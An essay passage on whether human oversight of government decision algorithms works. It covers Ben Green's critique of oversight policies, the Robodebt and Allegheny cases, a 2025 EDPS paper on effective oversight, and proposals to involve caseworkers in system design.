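In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies follow them. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that, according to research, people do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Checking that does not work mainly makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency can say that a human makes the final decision, the supplier can say that its product only advises, and the human reviewer becomes responsible for errors she was unlikely to catch.

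Green's evidence applies most strongly to rules that merely put a person in the process. It is weaker evidence about what people are capable of. Allegheny's call workers often made good decisions despite wrong scores, but they did not find the underlying fault. A policy that relied on them to guarantee the software's accuracy would therefore have failed.

He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For a debt program, the evidence could come from testing that oversight with planted false debts. The agency would bear the burden of proof before it sent anyone a debt letter.

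This remedy relies on reviewers who depend on what the agency tells them, and Robodebt shows that weakness. Cabinet and the Ombudsman both reviewed the scheme, but with incomplete or misleading information. Public review might have done better, but only if somebody had published the method, so that outsiders could ask how the software would obtain fortnightly earnings.

In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. The paper supports keeping oversight but sets conditions for making it effective. An overseer has to understand what the system is doing and have both the authority and the practical means to intervene. These conditions are close to information, competence and authority, and they would rule out many of the arrangements that Green criticises. The agency still judges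 whether it has met them, so Green's demand for evidence remains a good one.

The paper *From Human Intervention to Human Involvement* proposes focusing less on whether a person intervenes in each case and more on how people take part in designing and monitoring the system. This approach suits errors that come from a rule, because a caseworker who sees the formula before launch can ask how it would treat people who worked for half the year. Caseworkers at the Danish Business Authority already do something similar when they help build and retrain models.

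Involvement in design can't replace attention to individual cases, because nobody will foresee everything. It can also be nominal, as the union representing Centrelink staff said it was for those who raised concerns about Robodebt's design. A caseworker on a design panel who cannot delay the launch is not much better placed than one who sees a false debt but cannot cancel it.
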